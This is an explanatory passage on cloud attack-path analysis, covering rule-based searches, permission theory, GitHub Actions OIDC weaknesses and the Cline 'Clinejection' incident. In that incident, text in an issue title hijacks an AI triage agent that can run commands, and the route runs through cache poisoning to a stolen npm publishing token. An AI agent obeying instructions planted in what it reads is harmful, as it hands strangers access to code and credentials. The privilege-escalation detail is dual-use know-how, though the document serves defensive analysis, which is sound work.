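To show that A can control both R1 and R2, a program has to combine rules instead of following one edge at a time. It can search forward from an identity to find everything that identity can reach, which suits a team deciding whether to deploy an agent. It can also search backward from an outcome to find which identities and facts could lead to it, which suits whoever is responsible for the customer records.

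### Forward from the agent

The program keeps a list of everything it has established. The list starts with the facts about the account and the starting position, which here is control of A. In each round, the program finds the rules whose prerequisites are all on the list and adds their conclusions. It stops when a round adds nothing new.

```
known = starting position + facts about the account
repeat
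    new = conclusions of all rules whose prerequisites are all in known
    remove from new anything already in known
    add new to known
until new is empty
```

The shop's eight rules produce the following run.

| Round | New conclusions | Rules used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of F; possession of token S | 1 and 6 |
| 2 | Control of R1; control of R2 | 3 and 7 |
| 3 | Plaintext of C; unauthorised deployment | 4 and 8 |
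| 4 | Data loss | 5 |
| 5 | Nothing | None |

Rounds count steps of reasoning, not time. R1 and R2 both appear in round two, but an attacker might control R2 within minutes and have to wait for the nightly run of F to control R1.

The search also handles the case that the composite edge could not, in which R1 can copy the encrypted records but only R2 can decrypt them. Both roles are on the list after round two, so a version of rule 4 that requires both roles applies in round three.

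Rule 2 also applies in round three, because R2 is allowed to replace F's code. It adds no new conclusion, since control of F has been on the list since round one. The list alone therefore doesn't show that there are two ways to control F. To explain its results, the program has to record every rule that applies, even if it already has the conclusion.

A forward search can include steps that change the account's permissions. Kazdagli and colleagues ran a planning program, which looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, on the AWS configurations of 14 commercial organisations. In one of them, a user could take on a role, which could take on a second role, which could attach policies to roles. The user could therefore use the second role to attach an administrator policy to the first. The first role was not an administrator at the start, so the program had to add the fact that it had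 become one before it could use that fact.

### Backward from the outcome

The backward search begins with the outcome as its only goal. It finds every rule that concludes the goal and turns the rule's prerequisites into new goals. It stops when it reaches a goal that no rule concludes, which is either a fact about the account or control of an identity that an attacker could start from.

```
goals = {outcome}
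seen = {outcome}
while goals is not empty
    take one goal out of goals
    for each rule that concludes this goal
        record the rule
        for each of its prerequisites that is not in seen
            add it to seen
            if some rule concludes it, add it to goals
            otherwise record it as a fact or a starting point
```

This search needs the ninth rule, under which the contractors possess S if fact c1 holds. Starting from unauthorised deployment, it goes through these goals:

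| Goal | Rule | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised deployment | 8 | Control of R2, d1 |
| Control of R2 | 7 | Possession of S, s1, g1, g2 |
| Possession of S | 6 | Control of A, a2 |
| Possession of S | 9 | Control of the contractor group, c1 |

The backward search finds two starting points, the agent and the contractors. A forward search from the agent never reaches the contractors, because the agent gains no control over them. A shop that ran only the forward search would not know that the contractors can put code into production.

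The contractors can cause data loss too, although they have no permission on F or C. Working backward from data loss, the program reaches control of F, which has two rules. Rule 1 leads to A, and rule 2 leads through R2 to the token, which the contractors can read. A forward search from the contractors confirms this in six rounds, two more than the search from the agent takes.

A backward search can also reveal facts that nobody has checked. If no one had established what S gives access to, s1 would be missing from the facts, and a forward search from A would stop at the token without flagging the missing fact. A backward search from deployment would list s1 as a condition the route needs, so an analyst could check whether it holds.

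A backward search can run into loops. Suppose R1 could also read S. An attacker could then get S by controlling R1, R1 by controlling F, F by controlling R2, and R2 by holding S. The list of goals already seen stops the program from following this loop forever, but the loop is useless to an attacker who doesn't already hold one of the four. A forward search doesn't mistake the loop for an attack path, because it adds a conclusion only when everything the conclusion depends on is already true. A program can therefore search backward to find the relevant rules, then forward through those rules to check that the attack is possible.

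The search direction also affects how many searches a company has to run. With 300 agents and two outcomes to check, it needs either 300 forward searches or two backward ones.

### The smallest sets of facts

The program finds minimal prerequisite sets because a list of the rules that worked doesn't show which facts an attack needs. Each set contains enough facts to produce the outcome and none that the attacker could do without.

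The program can build these sets from the agent upwards. When a rule has several prerequisites, it combines the facts behind each of them. When several rules share a conclusion, it keeps a separate set for each. It then discards any set that contains the whole of another. Assuming control of A, the shop's rules give

possession of S: {a2}

control of R2: {a2, s1, g1, g2}

unauthorised deployment: {a2, s1, g1, g2, d1}

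control of F: {a1} or {a2, s1, g1, g2, d2}

Data loss follows from control of F once the program adds f1 and f2 (rule 3), r1 and r2 (rule 4) and e1 (rule 5). It therefore has two minimal sets:

{a1, f1, f2, r1, r2, e1}

{a2, s1, g1, g2, d2, f1, f2, r1, r2, e1}

The ten-fact set is minimal despite being longer, because it doesn't contain a1. Stopping A from replacing F's code would block the six-fact route but leave the ten-fact route open. The agent would steal the token, use the pipeline to act as R2, and have R2 replace the code. Both sets contain f1, f2, r1, r2 and e1, so these facts are obvious candidates for a cut.

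For the contractors, c1 replaces a2 in the ten-fact set and in the set for deployment. They have no equivalent of the six-fact route.

Minimal sets also keep irrelevant steps out of the results. Kazdagli and colleagues found that a plan can grow to any length by including harmless actions, such as reading a public data store. When they tried a planner designed to produce varied plans, the plans mostly differed only in the actions added to the same core path, such as listing files.

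### What the searches cost

Breadth-first search, a standard way to search a plain graph, visits every node one edge from the start, then every node two edges away, and so on. It processes each node and edge at most once, so it runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

Rules like the shop's can also run in linear time if the program avoids rechecking every rule in every round. The program gives each rule a counter for the prerequisites it still lacks. When something becomes true, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that lists it, and when a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's conclusion. For example, rule 7's counter starts at four, drops to one after facts s1, g1 and g2, and reaches zero with possession of S. The eight rules list 20 prerequisites in total, so the whole search takes 20 subtractions.

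This count assumes that the rules name particular things. A general rule such as "whoever may replace a function's code controls that function" has to be expanded into a separate rule for each principal and function it applies to. In a graph of 160,000 nodes, a general rule relating three nodes has about four quadrillion possible combinations, so a program has to generate only those that the account's permissions support.

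Kazdagli and colleagues had a similar problem. Translating general actions into a form their planner could search took longer than the search itself and was more likely to exhaust the computer's 64 gigabytes of memory. They therefore analysed each AWS account separately and split some accounts further into groups of users. They regard accounts as effective boundaries, but a search within one account can't find a path that crosses into another. Most of the plans they found had only two or three actions, one of which was choosing the user to compromise. This suggests that many users already had the permissions an attack needed, though the splitting may have hidden longer paths.

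AWSHound instead makes its authorisation decisions before anyone searches. Those decisions took up most of the 15 minutes of processing in SpecterOps's run over more than 500 accounts, and SpecterOps says it would most like to reduce that time. SpecterOps does not report times for collecting the data or searching the finished graph. A breadth-first search of the graph's 10.5 million edges should take an ordinary computer seconds.

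*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* claims that once its hypergraph is built, the number of operations per query grows with the square root of the system's size. The proofs are only sketches, and two of the four authors work for a company, Zetafence. The paper calculates a 100,000-fold speedup over an older approach for 1,000 users, but it reports a tenfold improvement from experiments. It also mentions that Mell and colleagues proved that standard operations on a related kind of access graph can be done in linear time.

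#### Listing every path

Checking whether a path exists takes little computation, but listing every path can be impossible. If ten roles can each assume any of the others, there are only 90 edges between them, but 109,601 paths lead from one chosen role to another without visiting any role twice.

Minimal prerequisite sets can multiply in the same way. Suppose an attacker has to take 20 steps in a row, and either of two facts is enough for each step. Forty rules describe this, but the choices combine into 2²⁰ minimal sets, more than a million.

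BloodHound users can ask for a shortest path instead. In the shop, that would show them the three-edge path from A to bucket C but not the seven-edge path through the token. The shortest path also may not have the fewest requirements. The three-edge path leads to data loss only if six facts hold, while the five-edge path from A to service D needs five.

Kazdagli and colleagues prove that finding the attack with the fewest actions is NP-hard when a step can have several requirements, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof uses an attack that must reach every data store on a list. Each available role gives access to some of them, and the attacker wants to use as few roles as possible. Choosing those roles is the set cover problem, which is known to be NP-hard. Checking whether the attack is possible at all is easy, because the attacker can try taking on every role.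 The proof lets one identity take on several roles in a single plan. The paper's own model rules this out, but the argument works for rules like the shop's, which have no such limit.

### A path across four accounts

SpecterOps built a demonstration organisation to show AWSHound finding a long path. The path starts with a user in the development account and ends at the management account, which a company uses to run its whole AWS organisation.

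| Step | What leads to the next position | Condition on the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user may replace the code of a function | The function has a tag marking it as development |
| 2 | The function runs as ReleaseWorkerRole | |
| 3 | That role may send commands to a virtual machine | |
| 4 | The machine carries DevOpsRunnerRole | |
| 5 | That role may take on StagingAutomationRole in the staging account | The request includes an external ID and a project tag |
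| 6 | That role may take on ProdEKSDeployerRole in the production account | The principal has a particular tag |
| 7 | That role may assign ProdEKSWorkloadAdmin to a program in a container cluster | |
| 8 | That role may take on OrgManagementBootstrapRole in the management account | The principal has a particular tag |
| 9 | That role may create an administrator role and take it on | |

The user's only policy permits changing the code of development functions. The acting identity changes seven times between that user and the final administrator role. Each condition looks like sensible scoping, and a review of the development account alone would find only sensible scoping.

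At step 5, a plain path search leaves the reader to connect two facts. AWSHound records the external ID as a condition on the edge, and its graph separately shows that DevOpsRunnerRole can read the stored value. The search doesn't connect them because the edge for reading a stored value isn't traversable. In a forward search over rules, "knows the external ID" would be a prerequisite of step 5 and the conclusion of an earlier rule, so the program would check it. The tags also need checking.

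SpecterOps put the path there deliberately. The path's author reports having seen every hop in practice at some time, which is evidence that each hop is realistic, but doesn't establish how often a whole chain this long occurs in one company.

### When gained abilities can disappear

*Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner et al., 2002) reported that red teams, which attack systems to test them, still drew attack graphs by hand, and that this was impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. Sheyner and colleagues built the graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for forbidden ones. They tested it on a small network with a firewall and an intrusion detector.

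A model checker has to consider combinations of conclusions. The shop's rules have seven possible conclusions, so an attack could be in any of up to 2⁷, or 128, states. With 100 conclusions, there could be up to about 10³⁰ states. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, also from 2002, Ammann and colleagues doubted that a model checker could directly handle a realistic set of attacks on even a modest network.

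Their solution was to assume that an attacker never loses an ability already gained. A program then doesn't need to track combinations, because it can add each conclusion once and keep it. The shop's search can add at most seven conclusions, and the larger one at most 100. The forward search described above depends on this assumption, as does MulVAL, a network analyser that Ou and colleagues introduced in 2005 and that uses attack steps written as Datalog rules. In 2006 they extended it to produce graphs of how each conclusion depends on the network's configuration. These graphs are polynomial in size, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

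In a cloud account, the assumption can make a search report paths that an attacker could not follow. Code planted in F can act as R1 only while F runs at night, and a pipeline job might hold R2's credentials for only a few minutes in the afternoon. If an outcome required both roles at the same moment, the search would report it even though the two never overlap. This problem doesn't arise when R1 copies the records and R2 decrypts them, because the copy remains after R1's credentials expire. An attacker's own actions can also prevent a later step. Replacing F's code might stop the sales report, which would defeat an attack that relied on a manager opening it.

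A search can also miss attack paths, which is worse for a defender. Suppose an explicit denial stops A from reading a bucket, but A has permission to delete the policy that contains the denial. A program that evaluates permissions once and then only adds conclusions from them will never discover that A can read the bucket after deleting the policy. Kazdagli and colleagues observe that deleting policies usually removes constraints on access and may allow privilege escalation. The program can account for this with a rule that concludes "the denial is gone" if the attacker controls A and A has permission to delete the policy. It would then evaluate the affected permissions again.

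### New roles and questions no program can settle

The theory of these limits long predates cloud computing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. If certain rights are present in the table, a command can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program permission to read it.

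Harrison and colleagues call a system safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that lacked it. Owners can usually give rights away, so asking whether a system is safe is useful only if the analyst first removes the subjects that everyone trusts not to do so. Kazdagli and colleagues similarly left administrators out of their analysis. An agent should be included, because attack-path analysis doesn't take its intentions into account.

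No algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape, and the subject's rights record the symbol in that square. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right in question appears exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state.

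Harrison and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. The table gives the main results, including later ones by Harrison and Ruzzo that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

| Kind of system | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | No |
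| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and each command tests at most two rights | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted or destroyed, and each command tests one right | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, in polynomial time for any fixed set of commands |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Take-grant model | Yes, in linear time |

The question can therefore be undecidable even if nothing is ever lost. The shop's search always finishes because its rules also create nothing, so there are only seven conclusions to add.

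Harrison and colleagues wrongly assumed that they could ignore deletions when each command performs a single operation, as Tripunitara and Li (2006) show in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Under the 1976 definition, a right leaks when it enters a cell that lacked it immediately before, so deleting a right and putting it back can count as a leak. Tripunitara and Li supply a corrected proof, and the general result still stands. They suggest that Harrison and colleagues probably meant to ask whether a right could appear where it was absent at the start, which is also closer to what a defender wants to know.

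#### A model with a fast answer

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave an algorithm for deciding whether a right can reach a given subject in the take-grant model, which is more restricted. As Bishop describes the model, permissions form a graph that only four rules can change. A subject with a "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A subject with a "grant" right over something can give that thing its own rights. Subjects can also create new nodes and remove rights. The algorithm runs in linear time even though subjects can create as many nodes as they like.

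Early work on take-grant assumed that everyone cooperates. Snyder later worked out when someone can steal a right, that is, acquire it without any original holder granting it. Testing for this also takes linear time. Theft is a closer model of an attacker who controls one agent.

Assuming a role in AWS resembles the take rule, but the take-grant model's fixed rules can't express everything in AWS. For example, they can't express that DevOpsRunnerRole can assume StagingAutomationRole only after obtaining the external ID. The linear-time result therefore doesn't apply to cloud accounts in general.

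Bishop also separates the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. If someone shows a user a document the user isn't allowed to read, the user gains the information without gaining the right to read the document. The shop's data loss works the same way. A never gains permission to read C, so the account could be safe in the 1976 sense for that right while the customer records leave through F. An analyst who checks only whether A can acquire that permission would miss the data loss.

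#### Permission to create roles

The difficulty from the 1976 proof also arises in a cloud account when an identity has permission to create roles. If A could create a role that could itself create roles, the list of possible conclusions would be infinite, and a forward search that gave each new role its own node might never finish.

In the most serious case, where a principal can give a new role administrator permissions and then assume it, AWSHound draws a composite edge from the principal to the whole account. It doesn't need to represent the individual roles, because none of them could do more within the account than an administrator can. Harrison and colleagues use a similar device in their proof for single-operation commands, where one subject can stand in for all the objects created.

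Permission to create roles is harder to analyze when it is restricted. Suppose the shop let A create roles and take them on, but attach only policies from an approved list. The program could add one imaginary role with every policy on the list and treat it as the most powerful role that A could make. This works if the approved policies only grant permissions. If some also contain denials, a role with fewer policies might be able to do things that the imaginary role can't, and the program may have to consider different combinations of policies, of which a list of 20 has more than a million.

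If a company capped the number of roles in its account, the number of possible states would be finite, so an algorithm could in principle decide every case. Harrison and colleagues make the same point about limits on real computers, but warn that such a bound doesn't make the question easy.

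## From a code repository to production

In the shop's rules, an attacker who holds token S can take control of role R2 in a single step, and R2 can replace the production service. That step works because the deployment pipeline runs code from the repository with the pipeline's own credentials. Changing anything else the pipeline loads during a build can have the same effect.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, runs workflows defined by files in the repository. Each file lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs to run, and each job is a series of commands run on a machine.

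### What starts a job and what it runs

A workflow might start when a developer pushes code, when somebody opens an issue (a public bug report or request), or at a set time each day. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public repository or propose a change through a pull request, so the trigger affects whether a stranger can start an attack path.

GitHub (2026) describes pull_request_target as among the most commonly misused workflow triggers. It lets a pull request from an outsider's fork start a workflow that has the original repository's token, secrets and cache access. This does little harm if the workflow only adds a label, but if it fetches and runs the proposed code, that code has all the workflow's privileges. In June 2026 GitHub released a version of its standard checkout step that blocks common forms of this mistake. An attack graph still needs an edge from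 the outsider's pull request to the workflow's privileges for workflows that fetch the code some other way.

Jobs also run scripts from the repository, for example to install dependencies or test the software. Anyone who can push to a branch can change that branch's scripts. If the push starts a job, as in the shop (fact g1), the job runs the changed scripts before anyone reviews them for merging.

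### Tokens, registries and caches

A release job needs permission to publish to a registry, the service that stores finished packages or container images and supplies them to users and servers. Many projects store a long-lived publishing token as a secret and give it to the job. Someone who steals the token can use it from another computer to publish directly to the registry, where the repository's review rules don't apply.

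Jobs often share a cache of downloaded dependencies so that the next run doesn't have to fetch them again. GitHub warns that a run restores cached files as they are, so developers should treat them as untrusted. If one job can write a file that another job later executes, the first can take over the second, even if the second has much more powerful credentials.

### Short-lived roles and the subject condition

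A job can also use identity federation to obtain a cloud role without a stored secret. The shop's pipeline does this with a signed token from GitHub that describes the job and follows the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard.

The trust policy usually checks the token's subject, a line of text that GitHub builds from facts about the job. By default, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the subject names the repository, followed by the job's environment if it has one. An environment is a label, such as "production", to which the repository's owners can attach rules. If the job has no environment, the subject contains "pull_request" if a pull request event started the workflow, and otherwise the branch or tag.

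Suppose repository G belongs to an organisation called "shop". Its trust policy could use any of these conditions:

| Required subject | Jobs that can obtain the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:shop/G:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch, unless they name an environment or a pull request event started them |
| `repo:shop/G:environment:production` | Jobs in G that name the production environment, on any branch its rules allow |
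| `repo:shop/G:*` | Jobs on any branch of G, for any pull request merge branch or in any environment |
| `repo:shop/*` | Jobs in any repository of the organisation |

The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any text. GitHub's setup guide for AWS uses the third form as an example, and the shop's role R2 has the same condition (fact g2). The job also needs permission to request an OIDC token, but someone who can push their own version of the workflow file can grant that permission there.

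With the environment condition, the subject no longer contains the branch, so an attacker could name the production environment in a workflow on an unreviewed branch and still match the condition. Both AWS and GitHub recommend protection rules, which can limit the branches that deploy to an environment. If the shop replaced its wildcard with the environment condition but added no such rule, the attack path would stay open.

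The AWS console makes it easy to grant broad access. Its form for a GitHub role requires an organisation name, but the repository and branch are optional and default to wildcards. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that under an organisation-wide condition, anyone who can write to one of the organisation's repositories can run a workflow that obtains the role. An agent with write access only to the documentation repository could then obtain a production role.

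Omitting the subject condition altogether is worse, because any GitHub user can then assume the role. According to Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, researchers found in 2023 that some companies had done this. AWS now rejects a GitHub trust policy whose subject condition is missing or consists only of a wildcard. But it checks this when someone creates or updates the policy, so an old role whose policy hasn't been edited since may still be open. For Terraform, another deployment service, AWS also refuses to issue credentials if the trust policy doesn't test the subject.

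According to Classmethod, teams often used wildcards because a trust policy that tested only the token's subject couldn't require both a particular branch and a particular environment. Since February 2026, AWS has let trust policies test other claims in GitHub's token, including the environment, branch reference and workflow (AWS, 2026). GitHub's setup guide still has an outdated note that AWS doesn't support them.

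A name in the subject can also pass to a new owner. If an organisation gives up its GitHub name, whoever registers it next could create a matching repository and assume any role that still trusts that repository name. To prevent this, GitHub (2026) announced permanent identifiers in the subject. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 use them by default, but older ones keep the previous format unless the owner opts in, renames the repository or transfers it.

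### Where a review can stop a path

Each of these mechanisms needs its own edge, and a review prevents a step only if the step can't happen without it.

| Edge | Other facts the step needs | Review or protection that can act as a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Person who can cause an event → job | The job runs something that the person can influence | Approval before the job starts |
| Person who can push code → job | The push starts the job, and the job runs the branch's scripts | Review before the code reaches a branch that starts the job |
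| Job that can write to a cache → job that restores from it | The second job executes a restored file | None in the ordinary review of source code |
| Job → stored publishing token | The job receives the token | Approval before the job can read the secret |
| Publishing token → package | The token is valid and covers the package | Approval at the registry |
| Package → production service or user's computer | Something installs the new version | Review before installation |
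| Job → cloud role | The subject matches, and the job can request an OIDC token | Branch protection, or rules on the environment |

Job edges need to start from separate nodes for each job, not from a single "pipeline" node. A test job with no secrets and a release job with a publishing token may belong to the same repository, and merging them would create false paths and hide the cache that connects them.

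A rule that requires review can fail if the pipeline can approve its own changes. The consultancy ConSol gives the example of a release workflow that automatically proposes a change to the release notes. If the repository's settings let workflows approve pull requests, the workflow could approve and merge that change itself. An analyst therefore has to record both the review rule and who or what can give the approval.

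### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. Its developers publish an extension for the VS Code editor and a command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line program. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had reported a flaw in Cline's pipeline, gives his account in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives Cline's account.

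On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a workflow that used an AI agent to triage issues on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on the job's machine. The workflow inserted the issue title directly into the model's instructions, so a stranger could use the title to try to make the agent run a program. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

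The workflow's GitHub permissions allowed it to read the repository and write to issues, but not to push code. Khan says the only secret directly exposed was a key for the AI model.

However, the workflow ran on the default branch and shared a cache with Cline's nightly release workflows. Those workflows had the tokens for publishing to npm and to two registries for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. If someone took over the triage job and altered the cache, the nightly release could run their code and expose the tokens.

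Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but anyone with the nightly tokens could bypass that step. The two extension registries tie a token to the publisher, so a token meant for nightly test versions could also publish the production extension. The nightly npm token could also publish production releases because Cline used the same package for both.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He says he had received no substantive reply when he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

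The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the claim, and on 11 February Cline told him that it had revoked every old publishing token, but somebody had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear there.

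At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed the agent program OpenClaw. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m., just under eight hours later, and revoked the token. It found that the main program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the previous release, and it describes OpenClaw as legitimate and the impact as low. The release was still an unauthorised deployment, because nobody at Cline had approved the change.

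### What the Cline graph establishes

The suspected route has six links:

```
any GitHub user
  → triage agent           opening an issue starts it
  → triage job             the agent can run commands
  → shared cache           jobs on the default branch can write to it
  → nightly release job    the job restores files from the cache
  → npm token              the job receives it as a secret
  → public Cline package   the token can publish new versions
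```

The evidence that each link was open is stronger than the evidence that the intruder followed all of them.

| Link | Why it was open | Evidence that someone used it |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | The workflow accepted issues from any GitHub user | Inferred |
| Agent to triage job | The agent had a command tool, and the model complied in all of Khan's tests | Inferred |
| Triage job to cache | GitHub gave the job write access | Suspicious failures in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February |
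| Cache to release job | The nightly workflow restored cached files | The same failures |
| Release job to token | The nightly npm workflow had the token | An anonymous claim to hold it, and its later use |
| Token to package | The token covered the production package | The publication on 17 February |

Khan tested the first part of the attack on a copy of the repository. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he denies having tested openly on Cline's own repository. The failed nightly runs showed a sign of a tool Khan had published for altering caches. This is good evidence that someone interfered with Cline's cache, but it doesn't show how that person got in. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious path and only presumes that whoever published version 2.3.0 exploited the same flaw.

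Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states the connection as fact. Cline's post-mortem is less direct. It explains how an attacker could have stolen the token and reports that a third party used it. The full path is the most likely explanation, but the incident is stronger evidence that an old publishing token still worked than that the agent obeyed an attacker. Cline had good reason to fix every weakness along the path, because each was exploitable whether or not this intruder used it.

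### Why a permission review would miss the cache

A reviewer who read the triage workflow's permissions would have found little cause for alarm, because the workflow couldn't push code and received no publishing secrets. Its file didn't mention a cache either, but Khan and Rizwan both explain that GitHub workflows could use the repository's cache anyway.

Existing cache entries couldn't be overwritten, and the triage workflow lacked permission to delete them, but Khan found that an attacker could still get altered files into the cache. Checking for delete permission would therefore have been misleading too. The graph needed an edge showing that the triage job could affect which files the next job restored, because no single permission described that effect.

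A forward search from the triage agent reaches Cline's public releases only if the graph includes the missing edge. Otherwise, it finds access to issues and the model key, then stops. The reviewer would have been more likely to notice the cache with a backward search, because the nightly workflow's file named it. Asking who could control the nightly job leads to the restored files, and then to every other job that could write them.

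CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, checks for unprivileged workflows that can poison a cache used by privileged ones. To find the whole attack path in Cline's case, such a check would also have to treat an issue title as a possible command when a model that can run commands reads it. Otherwise, it would find the link through the cache but not the start of the path.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that removes many of these edges. Workflows could previously read and write the cache regardless of which event triggered them. They now get read-only access to the default branch's cache if non-collaborators can trigger them. This appears to cover workflows triggered by new issues when any user can open one, although the announcement doesn't list new issues among its examples.

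The rule depends on who started the workflow, who may not be the person who wrote the text an agent reads. Scheduled workflows keep write access, so if Cline had run its agent nightly on the day's issues, the agent could have read the same stranger's text and still had permission to change the cache. This is another reason to use separate edges for an agent's trigger and the text it reads.

### What Cline's fixes changed

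Cline removed the triage workflows and said future automation of this kind would be limited to read-only operations, with no command access. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. Either change breaks the suspected path, but the second also protects against other ways of taking over a job that can write to the cache.

Cline now publishes to npm only through OIDC, so it no longer needs a long-lived npm token. Under this arrangement, called trusted publishing, the registry accepts a short-lived credential tied to an approved workflow. Plate (2026), writing for the security vendor Endor Labs, concluded from the package's metadata that Cline already had trusted publishing and that the intruder had bypassed it. If so, trusted publishing didn't prevent the attack because the old token still worked, which left the old edge in the attack graph.

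The company also now requires staff to check revoked credentials by testing the credential itself or matching its fingerprint, because the management page had misled them. Khan had also recommended a separate package and publisher for nightly releases, which would have stopped a nightly token from publishing to the production package. Cline's list of fixes doesn't include that separation.

Cline compared releases on all its distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February with its source code or authorised workflow runs, and found no other unauthorised version. This suggests that users received no other unauthorised release in that period, but someone could still have held a token without using it.

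### TanStack's release in May 2026

An attack on TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries, helps show how much protection Cline would gain from moving to trusted publishing. No AI agent was involved, but the attack passed through the same kind of cache. *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes on 11 May.

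According to Appwrite, which sells tools for building applications, a pull_request_target workflow ran code from an outsider's fork and later saved files to the original repository's cache. The release workflow restored those files, and the malicious code took a short-lived OIDC token from the running job's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

| Prerequisite | Cline | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
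| Way for a stranger to start | Open an issue | Open a pull request |
| Way to run the stranger's code | The agent obeys text in the issue (inferred) | The workflow runs the proposed code |
| Link to the release job | Shared cache | Shared cache |
| Publishing credential | Long-lived token, still valid days later | Short-lived token, taken during the release job |
| Human approval of the unauthorised release | Not required for the token | Not required for the token |

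Cline's suspected attack path depended on how a language model responded, whereas TanStack's workflow would run an outsider's code every time. After that first step, the two paths depended on nearly the same conditions. If a company removed its AI agent but left another untrusted job with access to the cache, an attacker would still have a path to production.

According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, TanStack had adopted trusted publishing so that there would be no long-lived token to steal, and every maintainer used two-factor authentication. These precautions didn't help because the attacker controlled code inside the approved release workflow. For Cline, removing the long-lived token prevents a repeat of the delayed publication on 17 February, but keeping untrusted files out of the release job is just as important.

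The malicious TanStack packages also had valid provenance, a signed record of how software was built. Cline has adopted such records too. They can expose a package published outside the approved build process with a stolen token, but they don't show that every file loaded during that process was safe.

The attack could also affect other companies' accounts. InfoQ (2026) reports that the TanStack malware searched developers' machines and build systems for credentials, including those for AWS. An agent that installed one of the packages could therefore have its cloud credentials stolen, even if it had no connection to TanStack's repository.

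Later in May, GitHub made staged publishing generally available on npm. The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that a staged package waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. If a package can be released only this way, an attacker who controls the release job still needs that approval to publish it. The approval is most useful if the maintainer compares the finished package with the expected one. Cline's unauthorised version changed only the version number and one installation instruction, and a maintainer could easily miss the added instruction when approving what looked like a routine release.

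## How far a reported path can be trusted

A search based only on the permissions in Cline's workflows would have missed the suspected route to the release token, because no permission described the shared cache. A missed path is a route that works but isn't reported, and a false path is a reported route that would fail if somebody tried it.

False paths waste investigators' time, and a team that has chased enough of them may stop reading the reports. A missed path can lead a company to give an agent credentials it would otherwise have withheld. It can also distort priorities. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about a cloud account, points out that underestimating how far an intruder could get from a resource lowers that resource's priority, even though it may be the one that matters most.

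A path works only if every edge in it works. If each edge has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, a path of n edges works with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three edges and 63% for nine. Real errors are seldom independent, since one uncollected policy can make many edges wrong at once, but a long path still usually needs more checking than a short one. The analysis can also miss a real path if the graph lacks one of its edges, unless another route leads to the same place.

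### Where the errors come from

Most gaps in a tool's information can cause either error, depending on what the tool assumes in place of the missing fact.

| What the tool doesn't know | How it can report a false path | How it can miss a real one |
|---|---|---|
| The details of a future request | It assumes that a condition will hold | It assumes that the condition will fail |
| Changes since the last collection | Somebody has removed a permission | Somebody has added one |
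| A policy it couldn't collect | The policy would have denied the request | The policy would have allowed it |
| What a secret opens | It lets the path continue, but the secret opens nothing | It ends the path at what is really a working token |
| A service it doesn't model | The service would have blocked a step, as a firewall can | The service would have made a step possible, as a build system can |
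| Credentials outside the organisation's systems | An outside service has already cancelled a token | A stranger holds a working key |

AWSHound assumes that an attacker meets any unknown conditions, but that key policies it hasn't collected would block the attacker. A defender therefore can't treat its output as an upper or a lower limit on what an agent can reach.

Credentials held outside the organisation leave the gap in the graph that is hardest to fill by collecting more data. When Google's model found working credentials in a public repository during Irregular's tests, a graph of the affected company's account could have shown what those credentials gave access to, but not that strangers could get them. A defender can partly compensate by running a forward search from every identity with a long-lived key, assuming that someone else has a copy of the key.

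### What AWSHound leaves out

SpecterOps publishes the omissions along with the tool, which makes it possible to work out which paths AWSHound can't report.

| Not collected | What the graph can't show |
|---|---|
| Network rules and routes | Whether a machine can send data out, or whether a stranger can connect to it |
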